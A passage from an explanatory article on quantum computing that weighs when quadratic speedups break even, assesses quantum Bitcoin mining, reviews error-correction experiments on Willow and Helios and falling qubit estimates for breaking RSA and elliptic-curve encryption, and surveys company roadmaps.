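| Trapped ions | 17 milliseconds | 6.5 months | 540 years |

### Where the two machines draw level

Suppose a classical computer needs N steps and a quantum computer √N. Let t_Q be the time for a quantum step and t_C the time for a classical one, and suppose the classical work divides evenly among P processors. The two finish together when

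√N × t_Q = N × t_C / P.

Solving for N gives the crossover point, and multiplying √N by t_Q gives the running time there:

N = (P × t_Q / t_C)², and break-even time = P × t_Q² / t_C.

Suppose a quantum step takes 1 millisecond and a classical step takes 1 nanosecond. A step here means one full check of a candidate, which can involve many gates. The table also includes a fourth-root speedup, where N classical steps become N^(1/4) quantum steps, and the earlier exponential example, where the classical method takes 2^n steps and the quantum method takes n².

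| Speedup | Classical processors | Crossover point | Running time there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 1 | N = 10^12 | 1,000 seconds |
| Quadratic | 1 million | N = 10^24 | 10^9 seconds, about 32 years |
| Fourth-root | 1 million | N = 10^16 | 10 seconds |
| Exponential | 1 | n = 30 | 0.9 seconds |
| Exponential | 1 million | n = 52 | 2.7 seconds |

A million processors make the quadratic break-even time a million times longer, but they only move the exponential crossover from n = 30 to n = 52. The crossover was at n = 4 when we counted only steps, so the slow quantum clock and the extra processors together reduce the exponential algorithm's advantage very little.

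Matching a classical computer's speed also isn't a reason to buy a quantum computer. Beyond the crossover point, the quadratic advantage grows only as the square root of the problem size. To finish ten times sooner than the classical computer, the quantum computer needs a problem a hundred times larger than at the crossover, and it has to run for ten times the break-even time. Against a million classical processors, that run would take about 320 years.

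Quadratic speedups could still save time if quantum steps get faster, because the formula squares the quantum step time. Cutting the step from a millisecond to a microsecond would reduce the 32 years to 1,000 seconds.

### Estimates from Google and Microsoft

Babbush and colleagues applied this calculation to a machine with only a few magic-state factories. In their most favourable case, each quantum step has 100 Toffoli gates and takes 17 milliseconds. They also assumed that a classical processor needs one clock cycle to match each Toffoli gate, which favours the quantum computer. A quadratic speedup then breaks even after 2.4 hours against one processor, but only after about a year against 3,000. The quantum computer may itself need thousands of classical processors just for decoding.

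Their more realistic case is simulated annealing, a method that improves a solution through many small random changes. For a standard test problem with 512 variables, a quantum step needs about 2,600 Toffoli gates and takes 440 milliseconds, while a classical step takes 7 nanoseconds. In the table, a cubic speedup means M quantum steps replace M³ classical ones, and a quartic speedup (the fourth-root speedup above) means they replace M⁴.

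| Speedup | 1 processor | 1,000 processors | 1 million processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 320 days | 880 years | 880,000 years |
| Cubic | 58 minutes | 1.3 days | 40 days |
| Quartic | 2.9 minutes | 29 minutes | 4.9 hours |

Even the 320-day figure is optimistic, because breaking even requires a problem that takes about 4 × 10^15 classical steps, and most problems of this size need far fewer. The cubic and quartic rows are hypothetical. Nobody expects a quartic speedup for annealing, and researchers know of only a few quartic speedups for any problem.

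In *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023), who did the work at Microsoft, compared a hypothetical quantum computer with a single special-purpose chip. The quantum computer had 10,000 logical qubits, 10-microsecond logical gates and direct connections between all qubits. The chip had as many transistors as Nvidia's A100, an AI chip from 2020. They asked how much work each function call, such as checking one candidate, could contain if the quantum computer had to beat the chip within a million seconds, or about 12 days.

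| Type of operation | Quadratic speedup | Cubic speedup | Quartic speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit floating-point multiplication | 0.2 | 45,800 | 2.8 million |
| Basic logic operation | 68 | 12.5 million | 712 million |

With a quadratic speedup, the budget allows less than one multiplication per call, or 68 basic logic operations, which is too few for any useful function. Hoefler and colleagues concluded that quadratic speedups are not enough and that the best prospects are exponential speedups on problems with little input data, especially in chemistry and materials science.

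Both estimates assume that classical computers can split up the work. Search, optimisation and random sampling usually allow this, but a task whose steps must run in sequence would be a better target for a quadratic speedup. Hoefler and colleagues tested the extreme case, where the classical chip does only one operation per clock cycle. The budget for a quadratic speedup then rises to several thousand floating-point operations per call, though they considered this case extremely unrealistic.

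### What newer hardware and codes change

The assumption of one-microsecond rounds has held up well. Google's Willow chip, announced in December 2024, ran rounds of 1.1 microseconds on a small code. Its decoder kept pace with the rounds, but its results arrived about 63 microseconds late on average, which delays any gate that has to wait for one.

Magic states now take far fewer resources to make. In 2024 Craig Gidney, Noah Shutty and Cody Jones at Google described magic state cultivation, which gradually grows a good state within one small patch of qubits. They estimated that this takes about as many resources as an ordinary logical controlled-NOT. Most of the saving is in qubits, which a designer can use to make more states in parallel. Also in 2024, Hengyun Zhou and colleagues found that machines with flexible connections, such as neutral-atom arrays, could perform many logical operations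 in a fixed number of rounds instead of a number that grows with the code distance.

Babbush and colleagues had already calculated how faster Toffoli gates would change the break-even time in the annealing example. Against 1,000 classical processors, gates ten times faster reduce it from 880 years to 8.8 years. A hundredfold gain, which would make Toffoli gates require about the same resources as Clifford gates, reduces it to 32 days, and a thousandfold gain to 7.7 hours. The newer methods could therefore make some quadratic speedups worth reconsidering. But Babbush and colleagues also note that annealing can in practice use a million processors, and the break-even time against those is still 88 years with the hundredfold gain.

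Classical computers are improving too. If processing power per dollar grows by 49% a year, Epoch AI's estimate for AI chips, quantum steps have to become 22% faster every year to keep the break-even time for a quadratic speedup from growing.

Recent studies are still pessimistic about quadratic speedups. *Quantum-Accelerated Self-Consistent Field* (2026) proposes a chemistry method based on Grover's search, but accepts that a modest fault-tolerant machine is unlikely to gain much from a quadratic speedup. It adds that better error correction could change this. Dallaire-Demers cites work by Brehm and Weggemans that reaches a similar conclusion for lattice sieving, a technique for attacking newer forms of encryption. Improvements in error correction may also have a limit. *Fault-tolerant quantum computation cannot be achieved with constant spacetime overhead* (2026) claims that the overhead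 of error correction, measured in qubits multiplied by time, can't stay at a fixed multiple of the original computation as computations grow. Large reductions are still possible at practical sizes.

### Fitting on the machine and beating one of equal price

Break-even times don't account for whether a large enough quantum computer exists or what it costs. Choi and colleagues include both in their definition of quantum economic advantage, which a problem has if an existing quantum computer can solve it faster than a classical computer of similar price. The problem therefore has to be small enough to fit on the quantum computer and large enough to be past the crossover point. As quantum computers gain qubits and speed, the range between those limits should open up and widen.

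In their main example, the slowdown is a factor of a million, from a clock 10,000 times slower and a further factor of 100 for error correction. Grover's search then breaks even at 10^12 items. A human genome has about 10^9 letters, so a quantum search would start to help at around a thousand genomes, and only if the time spent loading the data could be spread over many searches. If the items are combinations of yes-or-no choices instead of stored data, 40 choices are enough to produce about 10^12 items.

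The size of the slowdown is uncertain, and the crossover point for search grows with its square. Choi and colleagues also tried slowdown factors of 10,000 and 100 million, which put the crossover at 10^8 and 10^16 items. The higher factor deserves more weight than the label "pessimistic" suggests. From IBM's and Amazon's rental prices, they calculated that classical computers perform about a million times as many operations per dollar as quantum computers, before accounting for error correction. Their factor of 100 for error correction increases the gap to 100 million.

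Their estimate of when the search would fit on a machine was also optimistic. The search needs about 40 logical qubits, or 40,000 physical qubits at their ratio of 1,000 to 1. They extrapolated from IBM's plans that this would be possible in 2026 or 2027, but Gershteyn and Alber put the best machines of June 2026 at roughly 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits.

The online calculator that Mejia and colleagues built on this framework lets users enter their own assumptions. It adds classical parallel processing, yearly rates of improvement, and a penalty for machines whose qubits can interact only with their neighbours. It also treats whether a quantum computer finishes sooner and whether it costs less as separate questions. More classical processors shorten the wait but do not reduce the total number of operations, so parallel processing reduces the quantum computer's advantage in time but not in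 cost.

Mejia and colleagues found that their dates for breaking RSA-2048 depend mostly on how quickly the number of usable qubits grows, because the speedup is so large that the machine is useful as soon as the problem fits on it. Their dates for Grover's search depend instead on the speed gap. The default inputs for neutral atoms are a slowdown of about 126,000, 100 million classical processors, and improvements of 10% a year in both speed and cost. For a search through 10^20 candidates, the calculator's formulas then imply an advantage after about 34 years. Multiplying either the slowdown or the number of processors by ten adds about 11 years.

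The calculator's earliest dates need care because they mark the first advantage at any problem size, and the definition of economic advantage sets no limit on how long a computation may take. The calculator gives 2025 for search on machines from QuEra, a maker of neutral-atom computers, although Mejia and colleagues call the company's roadmap overly optimistic. With the default inputs, the crossover is at about 10^26 candidates, where the quantum and classical computers would each take about ten years.

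### Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin mining looks like an ideal use for Grover's algorithm because it is a search with no clues, little input data and a large reward. Miners try different versions of a short block of data until its hash, a random-looking number that a fixed procedure computes from the data, falls below a target. In June 2026, finding a valid block took about 2^79 attempts on average. Grover's algorithm would need about 2^40 rounds.

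Each of those rounds has to compute the hash on encoded qubits, which takes 474,168 non-Clifford gates in the circuit that Gershteyn and Alber use. For comparison, Hoefler and colleagues calculated a budget of 68 basic logic operations for a quadratic speedup.

Gershteyn and Alber start from *Quantum attacks on Bitcoin, and how to protect against them* (2017), in which Aggarwal, Brennen and colleagues considered a quantum computer with 4.4 million physical qubits and a gate speed of 66.7 MHz. They divided the number of hashes a classical miner would need by the time the quantum search would take, which gave an effective rate of 13.8 billion hashes a second. An off-the-shelf mining machine at the time could compute 14 trillion. Gershteyn and Alber raise the gate speed to 100 GHz and get about 21 trillion hashes a second, roughly a tenth of the rate of one modern mining unit. The whole network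 is equivalent to about 4.3 million such units.

The 21 trillion matches the 2017 figure scaled up for gate speed alone. But Grover's advantage also grows with the difficulty of the search, which is now about 140 times that of the 2017 benchmark. Under Aggarwal and colleagues' formula, this raises the effective rate about twelvefold, to roughly that of one mining unit. That result still assumes gates twice as fast as the limit they considered optimistic.

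Even that comparison is too favorable to the quantum computer, because it assumes the search can run to the end. A full search at 100 GHz would take decades, but the network finds a new block about every ten minutes, and all miners then have to start again. The chance of success grows with the square of the number of rounds, so a Grover search that stops after ten minutes has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of finding a block, compared with about one in four million for an ordinary mining unit.

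Adding quantum computers speeds up a search much less than adding classical ones. If K quantum computers split N candidates equally, each needs about √(N/K) rounds to search its share, so the search is only √K times as fast as with one machine. A hundred quantum computers are therefore ten times as fast as one, while a hundred classical mining units are a hundred times as fast as one. Gershteyn and Alber estimate that controlling 51% of the mining network would take about 7 × 10^13 quantum computers. Correcting for today's mining difficulty reduces that to about 5 × 10^11, still more than 50 for every person on Earth.

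In work funded by the quantum security company BTQ Technologies, Dallaire-Demers estimated that mining Bitcoin with quantum computers at the difficulty of January 2025 would take about 10^23 physical qubits and 10^25 watts, compared with 15 gigawatts for the existing network. He assumed several watts per qubit. The most optimistic estimate he cites is a few thousand times lower, which would still put the total above 10^21 watts. Researchers at Google, the Ethereum Foundation and Stanford also dismiss quantum mining in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), because error correction uses up nearly all of Grover's speedup and specialised parallel hardware gives classical miners a much larger advantage. They do take the threat to Bitcoin's signatures seriously, because an attacker there would use Shor's algorithm.

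## How far are today's machines from the size that matters?

The largest quantum computers of 2026 have about a thousand physical qubits, and those with the best error correction have about a hundred. Thomas Wong of Creighton University told New Scientist that known useful applications need on the order of 100 logical qubits (The Vanguard USA, 2026). Recent designs for codebreaking machines need 1,200 to 1,400 logical qubits. The number of physical qubits needed for each logical qubit depends mainly on how fast errors fall as the code grows, and that rate improved a great deal in 2026.

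### Willow and Helios

In 2024 Google stored a logical qubit on Willow, a chip with 105 superconducting qubits, using surface codes of distance 3, 5 and 7. At distance 7, the logical qubit had about 1,400 errors per million rounds of error correction. Each increase of 2 in distance cut the error rate by a factor of about 2.14, a figure that Naru News' *What is quantum error correction* also gives. Scientific American's *Google's Quantum Computer Makes a Major Breakthrough in Error Correction* called the advance substantial but judged Willow far from any practical application.

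Two years later the American-British company Quantinuum measured a much steeper fall on Helios, a machine with 98 barium ions. Electric fields hold the ions and can bring any two together for a gate. In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) used colour codes, which place data qubits at the corners of a honeycomb pattern and run two checks on each face. In each run they prepared a logical qubit, put it through 20 rounds of checks, and measured whether it had changed.

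| Distance | Data qubits | Including check qubits | Runs | Failures | Errors per million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 13 | 15,840 | 178 | 550 |
| 5 | 19 | 37 | 21,600 | 17 | 38 |
| 7 | 37 | 73 | 29,000 | 3 | 5 |

A line fitted through the three results shows errors falling twelvefold per step, with a likely range of 10 to 15. The last row is based on three failures, so the true rate at distance 7 could easily be anywhere from 3 to 9 per million. The first step cut errors about fourteenfold and the second about eightfold, but with so few failures that difference may be chance. Live Science's *A new record in quantum error correction* compares the 5 errors per million with 772 for Willow, which Google reached after 2024 by tuning the chip better.

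Much of the improvement came from reducing leakage. A barium ion has eight closely spaced energy levels, and the qubit uses two of them. An ion that leaks into one of the other six spoils every gate it takes part in until something returns it. Lavasani and colleagues used laser pulses to push leaked ions back, which cut the share of leaked ions by a factor of 6.5 and the logical error rate at distance 5 by a factor of eight. The pulses fit into time the machine already spends cooling its ions, so they don't slow it down.

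A month earlier, the same company had tried a more compact code on Helios. Berthusen, Lavasani and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions*, stored two logical qubits in 20 data qubits and measured 46 errors per logical qubit per million rounds. The October experiment's error rate was about nine times lower, but it used 37 data qubits per logical qubit instead of 10.

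### Why a good memory is not yet a computer

Besides keeping its contents unchanged, which is all a memory has to do, a quantum computer has to run gates between logical qubits, supply magic states, and decode its error checks in time to choose the next operation.

Helios has made some progress with gates. Lavasani and colleagues ran long sequences of random Clifford operations on two logical qubits. At distance 5 they found 7 errors per 100,000 operations, compared with 95 for the same sequences on bare physical qubits. That is about twice the error rate of the memory at distance 5, which makes 3.8 errors per 100,000 rounds. New Scientist described the gate error as roughly ten times the memory error, but it compared gates at distance 5 with a memory at distance 7. Gates could not be tested at distance 7 because two such blocks need 146 qubits, more than Helios has. Steven Flammia of Virginia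 Tech told New Scientist that it remains to be seen whether error rates stay this low when logical qubits run more complex operations.

These results do not yet include magic states. Lavasani and colleagues say the next thing to demonstrate is preparing good magic states in the colour code. Berthusen and colleagues tested part of a possible way to supply them by entangling a logical qubit in a surface code with two in their compact code. The resulting state was at least 99.9% accurate. A machine could make magic states in one code and use the same link to transfer them to another, but the experiment did not transfer any.

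In both experiments the researchers decoded the checks afterwards. On 2 December 2026 Quantinuum (2026) announced a computation on Helios in which an Nvidia graphics processor decoded the checks during the run. The computation branched seven times, each time depending on decoded results, which gave 2^7, or 128, possible paths. One of the two codes used packs eight logical qubits into 30 physical ones, which makes decoding harder. Quantinuum believes this is the first universal fault-tolerant computation guided by a graphics processor in real time.

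In a separate benchmark, decoding lowered the error per layer of operations fifteenfold, from 10.79% to 0.719%. At the lower rate, an error occurs on average after about 140 layers, while codebreaking takes at least tens of millions of gates.

Real-time decoding is easier on Helios because the machine is slow. Lavasani and colleagues' neural-network decoders took up to half a millisecond per round, which they describe as ten times faster than the machine produces its checks. That implies each round lasts several milliseconds, dozens of times longer than the 0.1 milliseconds that Babbush and colleagues assumed for trapped ions in 2020.

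### Extending the trend to one error in a trillion

If errors keep falling twelvefold each time the code distance rises by 2, the rate of 5 errors per million rounds at distance 7 would fall to 1.7 per trillion at distance 19 and 0.14 per trillion at distance 21. A colour code of distance d uses (3d² + 1)/4 data qubits per logical qubit, which is 271 at distance 19 and 331 at distance 21. A machine with 100 logical qubits would therefore need 27,100 data qubits at distance 19 or 33,100 at distance 21.

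Quantinuum projects that 100 logical qubits at this error rate would need about 30,000 physical qubits, which agrees with the number of data qubits alone. Helios also used nearly one check qubit for each data qubit, so a larger machine built the same way would need 54,000 to 66,000 physical qubits, plus space for making magic states. Reusing each check qubit several times per round would reduce the total but make the rounds longer.

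The next table shows how much depends on the rate at which errors fall. Each row extrapolates from a measured result until the error rate is below one in a trillion. The second row uses the eightfold improvement from Helios's last step.

| Starting point | Fall per step | Distance needed | Data qubits for 100 logical qubits | Including check qubits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helios, fitted trend | 12 | 21 | 33,100 | 66,100 |
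| Helios, last step only | 8 | 23 | 39,700 | 79,300 |
| Willow, 2024 | 2.14 | 63 | 396,900 | 793,700 |

The Willow row is close to the 900,000 physical qubits that Quantinuum estimates a competing superconducting machine would need. For Helios, the exact rate matters little, since a fall from twelvefold to eightfold adds only a fifth to the number of qubits. The main uncertainty is whether the trend, which researchers have measured for only two steps, will continue for another seven or eight. Robin Blume-Kohout of Sandia National Laboratories, who was not involved, said in a company statement that he expects a scaled-up system to reach useful reliability with less than a million physical qubits.

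If a machine had 100 logical qubits, each with one error per trillion rounds, it could run for about ten billion rounds before an error would be expected in any of them. At Helios's speed, that would take a year or more. The machine would still be too small for codebreaking. With the same code at distance 19, 1,200 logical qubits need about 325,000 data qubits, more than 3,000 times Helios's total qubit count.

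### Why estimates for codebreaking keep falling

In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå of Sweden's KTH Royal Institute of Technology estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million physical qubits. Gidney lowered the estimate to under a million in 2025. In February 2026 Iceberg Quantum, an Australian start-up, published a design called Pinnacle that needs under 100,000.

Two studies in March 2026 also covered 256-bit elliptic-curve encryption, which protects Bitcoin and much internet traffic. The first was *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, by the group from Google, the Ethereum Foundation and Stanford. The second was by Madelyn Cain and colleagues at Caltech and the start-up Oratomic, who designed a machine made of neutral atoms. All five estimates assume that about one physical operation in a thousand fails.

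| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Other hardware assumptions | Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå (2019) | RSA-2048 | 20 million | flat grid, links between neighbours only, 1-microsecond rounds | 8 hours |
| Gidney (2025) | RSA-2048 | under 1 million | same | under a week |
| Pinnacle (2026) | RSA-2048 | under 100,000 | 1-microsecond rounds, links between distant qubits | about a month |
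| *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies* (2026) | 256-bit elliptic curve | under 500,000 | superconducting flat grid | minutes |
| Cain and colleagues (2026) | both | about 10,000 to 13,000 | movable neutral atoms, rounds of about a millisecond | a few days for elliptic curves, but with 26,000 atoms |

Gidney's reduction in 2025 came from three changes. The first was a method of arithmetic that André Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher published in 2024. The 2019 design holds several 2,048-bit numbers in logical qubits. The newer method calculates remainders for many small primes, one at a time, and adds each contribution to a short running total that keeps only the leading digits. This cut the logical qubits from about 6,200 to about 1,400 but raised the Toffoli gates from under 3 billion to 6.5 billion. Second, Gidney stored idle logical qubits about three times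 as densely by adding a second layer of checks across groups of surface-code patches. Third, he saved more space by making magic states through cultivation.

Most of that saving in qubits came from running the computation for longer. Twenty million qubits for 8 hours is 160 million qubit-hours, and a million qubits for a week is 168 million. Pinnacle uses 100,000 qubits for a month, which is about 72 million qubit-hours, so it also reduces the total amount of computation.

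Pinnacle does this by replacing the surface code with quantum low-density parity-check (qLDPC) codes, in which each check still involves only a few qubits, but those qubits can be far apart. This lets one block hold many logical qubits. Elbalad's *الحوسبة الكمومية تحتاج خمس سنوات على الأقل للتفوق على الحواسيب الفائقة*, which summarises an analysis by Dan Olds in The Register, reports that these codes need long-range connectors and more complicated control and decoding. Designers therefore can't simply load them onto an existing chip. Some proposed versions need only 10 to 50 physical qubits per logical qubit, compared with 500 to 2,000 for the surface code.

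The elliptic-curve estimate is low because the numbers are 256 bits long instead of 2,048, so the arithmetic takes far fewer gates. The group found one circuit with 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and another with 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million. They withheld the circuits to avoid helping attackers, but released a cryptographic proof that lets others confirm the counts without seeing the designs.

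Cain and colleagues combined small circuits with codes that hold many logical qubits per block. Neutral atoms suit these codes because lasers can move any atom next to any other. For a circuit with 1,200 logical qubits, a machine with 10,000 atoms has about eight atoms per logical qubit, including the space for magic states. Such a machine would be only about ten times the size of the largest machines in June 2026.

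Such a small machine has to do most of its work in sequence. Cain and colleagues estimate that a machine with 26,000 atoms could break an elliptic-curve key in a few days and RSA-2048 in ten to a hundred times as long. Both would take longer with 10,000 atoms. This makes little difference for some attacks, because an encrypted archive is just as useful to a spy next year. But a Bitcoin transaction reveals a key, and an attacker may have only about ten minutes to break it, so only the fast superconducting machine threatens transactions in progress. A machine that needs a month per key can also break only 12 a year, while the 2019 design could break about 1,100.

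Longer runs also require better qubits. A week contains 6 × 10^11 rounds of one microsecond, so 1,400 logical qubits would have more than 8 × 10^14 chances for a logical error. An error rate of one in a trillion would therefore be far too high for Gidney's design, which needs a rate closer to one in a quadrillion.

Neither Willow nor Helios meets the assumptions behind the superconducting estimates. At one failure in a thousand operations, the surface code's logical error rate should fall about tenfold with each step up in code distance, but on Willow it fell by a factor of only 2.14. Helios's gates are accurate enough, but its error-correction rounds take thousands of times longer than the assumed microsecond. At one 3.5-millisecond round each, the 6.5 billion Toffoli gates in Gidney's circuit would take about nine months.

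### What gets in the way of building more qubits

A superconducting chip operates about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero, and cables carry its control signals in from outside the refrigerator. If every qubit needs two cables, half a million qubits need a million cables, and each one lets in heat. Olds expects a machine with hundreds of thousands of physical qubits to need its own building, with cooling and control electronics that draw megawatts. Engineers hope to move some of the electronics inside the refrigerator and to link several refrigerators, but the electronics produce heat and the links are less reliable than gates on a chip.

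Manufactured qubits also differ from one another and drift over time, so they have to be calibrated. Ars Technica's *Quantum error correction can constantly recalibrate a processor* (2026) describes calibration as one of many less prominent problems engineers must solve before these machines can compute. A physicist can tune a hundred qubits before an experiment, but a week-long computation can't stop to recalibrate them.

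Researchers from the University of Regensburg, MIT and elsewhere studied one cause of drift, according to Chip.pl's *Komputery kwantowe przegrywały z niewidzialnym wrogiem. Naukowcy znaleźli na niego sposób* (2026). The frequency of their superconducting qubit kept jumping between two values only 0.007% apart, probably because of a microscopic defect in the material. They quickly measured the frequency before each sequence of operations and adjusted the control pulses to match. This lowered the average gate error on that single qubit from 0.14% to 0.065%.

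Ions and neutral atoms of one isotope are identical, so they have no manufacturing differences. But the machine has to hold them, move them and aim lasers at them. Helios performs its two-qubit gates in only eight zones, so its ions have to be moved through them in turn. At the same ratio of zones to ions, a machine with 30,000 ions would need about 2,400 zones, each with precisely aimed laser light. Moving the ions already causes errors at the present size. Lavasani and colleagues attribute 43% of the errors that limit their code to two-qubit gates and another 36% to memory errors, mostly from transport.

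Neutral atoms sometimes escape the laser beams that trap them. An error-correcting code can tolerate a missing atom fairly well if the machine detects which one is gone, but a machine running a computation for days has to replace its atoms many times over. In 2025 a group at Harvard and MIT kept an array of about 3,000 atoms filled for more than two hours by continually loading new ones. Caltech researchers trapped 6,100 atoms that year. These arrays are close to the size that Cain and colleagues call for, but neither group ran an error-corrected computation across the whole array.

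### Whether errors stay independent

All these projections assume that errors are mostly independent, or at least that large groups of qubits rarely fail together. A code of distance 7 fails when four errors occur in the wrong places. If errors are independent and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring, a particular set of four has a one-in-a-trillion chance. But if a single event can cause all four, the code fails as often as that event happens, and a code of distance 21 may fail just as often.

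The mathematician Gil Kalai has argued since the 2000s that noise will keep large quantum computers from ever reaching the quality that good error-correcting codes require, because he conjectures that errors on strongly entangled qubits tend to occur together. The physicist Mikhail Dyakonov doubts that anyone could ever control all the continuously varying amplitudes of such a machine. With 1,000 qubits, it would have 2^1000 of them, or about 10^301.

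Dyakonov's objection has a fairly convincing answer. Each error-correction check has only two possible results, and measuring it turns a small drift into either no error or a definite one that the machine can undo, so error correction never adjusts amplitudes one by one. Whether Kalai's objection holds depends on how real machines behave. Theorists have proved that error correction still works with some kinds of correlated noise, provided the correlations weaken fast enough with distance in space and time, but no theorem guarantees that this happens in a particular machine.

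Willow and Helios count against the strongest form of his conjecture. An encoded logical qubit is a highly entangled state, and in both machines errors fell steadily as that state grew. Lavasani and colleagues also looked for correlations directly and found that, on Helios, the result of a check was noticeably correlated only with checks in the same round and the rounds just before and after.

Other experiments did find errors that persist or occur together. In 2024 Google's researchers also tested Willow with a simpler code, which corrects only one of the two basic types of error and can therefore reach distance 29 on a small chip. The error rate stopped falling at about one in 10 billion rounds because something disturbed many qubits at once about every hour, which would be about 170 times in a week-long computation.

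Problems can also build up gradually. *Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory* (2026) describes an experiment on an IBM processor in which a larger code helped less as the memory ran longer. Over runs of up to 150 rounds, the error per round rose, and the results of checks far apart in time became correlated.

In November 2026, 72news.ru, citing the Russian newspaper Vzglyad, wrote that physicists had encountered a more fundamental problem, errors that correction could not remove, which cast doubt on the practical use of quantum computers. It named neither the physicists nor a paper, so the claim carries little weight by itself. A preprint from the same month describes such a problem, but nothing shows it was the source of the story.

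That preprint, *Resolving and Suppressing Temporally Correlated Noise in Quantum Error Correction* (2026), concerns qubits that heat pushes into an energy level outside the two used for computing, where they can stay for many rounds. A logical operation at distance d takes about d rounds, and if a fault lasts for more than about half of them, the wrong readings outnumber the right ones.

Up to about distance 7, ordinary short-lived errors dominate and the code improves about twofold per step, as expected. Beyond about distance 9, the model in the preprint predicts that long-lived errors dominate during logical operations. A larger code then has more qubits in which such an error can start, and running the operation for more rounds brings only slow improvement. Direct measurements confirmed that the excited level was the limiting cause. Codebreaking designs for superconducting machines use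 distances of about 25, so these errors would keep them from working unless engineers reduce them.

Engineers have reduced similar errors before. Earlier Google chips could not get below about one error in a million rounds because cosmic rays and other radiation disturbed many qubits at once. Redesigning the superconducting circuits lowered that minimum about ten-thousandfold. The new long-lived error is a form of leakage, for which Helios and some superconducting machines already have partial remedies. So far, each limit has had an identifiable physical cause, which Kalai's conjecture would not lead us to expect.

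Larger machines may still reveal limits that small ones can't. *Correlated decoding loses the surface code's effective distance below threshold* (2026) found one in the decoding software. Some decoders improve their accuracy by sharing information between the two types of check, but when physical errors are rare, this can lead them to choose the wrong correction. At distance 7, three errors instead of four can then cause a failure. Present machines make so many errors that the flaw hardly shows, and designers can avoid it by changing the decoder. The evidence from Helios is also limited because its runs lasted only 20 rounds, far fewer than the 150 over which errors built up on the IBM processor.

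## When is a large quantum computer expected?

IBM and Quantinuum both plan to build a large fault-tolerant quantum computer in 2029, while forecasts for a codebreaking machine range from 2027 to 2060 and later. The dates differ partly because experts disagree about how fast the technology will improve, and partly because the forecasts are for different machines.

### Three machines that forecasts confuse

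A first fault-tolerant machine would have about 100 to 200 logical qubits. A codebreaking machine needs 1,200 to 1,450 in recent designs, and it must run at least 70 million Toffoli gates for an elliptic-curve key or 6.5 billion for RSA-2048. An economically useful machine has no fixed size, because usefulness depends on what the answers are worth and what the machine costs. A single profitable application could pay for one. Usefulness across many tasks is harder to achieve, and the commonly cited dates rarely refer to it.

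Forrester's *Practical Quantum Computing By 2030 Is Likely* gives 2030 as the date both for quantum computers that offer a real competitive advantage and for ones that can break RSA-2048. But a machine might reach one of these milestones without the other. A machine with 200 logical qubits might simulate a valuable material without threatening any encryption, and one that can break encryption might have no buyers except intelligence agencies.

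In November 2025 Aaronson called it a live possibility that a fault-tolerant quantum computer would run Shor's algorithm before the next American presidential election, in November 2028. This forecast is also easy to misread, because factoring 15 would be enough to fulfil it, and that takes a tiny fraction of the qubits needed for RSA-2048.

*Brace for impact* (Dallaire-Demers, Doyle and Foo, 2025) proposes tracking progress between those two points with 20 versions of the elliptic-curve problem that protects Bitcoin, using numbers from 6 to 256 bits long. It estimates that solving the smallest version would take under 10,000 physical qubits and less than a minute on good hardware. When it was written, no group had run Shor's algorithm from start to finish on any problem of this kind.

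### What the companies plan

A roadmap is a statement of intent from a company that wants customers and investors, so it is weak evidence about dates. It is better evidence of how large a machine the engineers are trying to build.

IBM's plan is the most detailed. Its 2029 machine, Starling, is meant to run 100 million operations on 200 logical qubits, according to Techzine's *IBM builds first fault-tolerant quantum computer Starling*. A successor, Blue Jay, is meant to run a billion operations on 2,000 logical qubits, and IBM's roadmap schedules it for 2033 or later. IBM (2026) plans to spend more than $10 billion on quantum computing over five years.

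Starling could run roughly enough operations to break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key, but it would have only about a sixth of the logical qubits needed. Blue Jay would have enough of both, but its billion operations would fall short of the 6.5 billion Toffoli gates in Gidney's circuit for RSA-2048. These comparisons overstate what the machines could do, because they count each Toffoli gate as one operation when it usually takes several. If IBM kept exactly to its schedule, it could threaten elliptic-curve encryption in about 2033 and RSA-2048 some time later.

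IBM is still far from 100 million operations. Its Nighthawk r2 processor, introduced in September 2026, supports about 7,500 operations on 120 qubits, and the next version should run 10,000 operations on 520 qubits, according to IT-Online's *IBM’s Quantum Nighthawk adds speed and quality* (2026). Reaching 100 million depends on error correction, which IBM intends to test on a different chip, Kookaburra. That chip is meant to combine a memory for encoded qubits with a unit that computes on them. It was due in 2026, and Xataka expected IBM to present it in November (*IBM prepara Kookaburra*).

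IBM also has to spread Starling's qubits over many chips. It has connected Nighthawk chips with couplers that transfer a quantum state with 99.3% accuracy, and must cut the errors sevenfold to reach its target of 99.9%. In August 2026 IBM joined two refrigeration modules designed to link hundreds of chips, and cooled them together to within 15 thousandths of a degree of absolute zero.

Dallaire-Demers and colleagues collected the roadmaps of other companies:

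| Company | Hardware | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Quantinuum | trapped ions | Apollo, a fault-tolerant machine, in 2029 |
| IonQ | trapped ions | from 100 physical qubits in 2025 to 2 million in 2030 |
| Google | superconducting circuits | from 105 physical qubits to 1 million |
| Alice & Bob | superconducting "cat" qubits | useful quantum computers by 2030 |
| Diraq | silicon spin qubits | 10 million physical qubits by 2033 |

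IonQ's plan requires the number of qubits to double about every four months for five years. Its current machine is the Superion 256, and IonQ will supply several further generations to government testers up to 2029.

QuEra, a neutral-atom company, announced in 2024 that it would reach 100 logical qubits in 2026, using more than 10,000 physical ones. Gershteyn and Alber note that by late 2025 a system from Harvard, MIT and QuEra had up to 96 logical qubits on only 448 atoms. That is fewer than five atoms per logical qubit, far too few to reach the error rates that long computations need. A company can therefore announce 100 logical qubits well before it has a machine like Starling, so the error rate or the number of operations is a better guide than the qubit count.

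### Official assessments and deadlines

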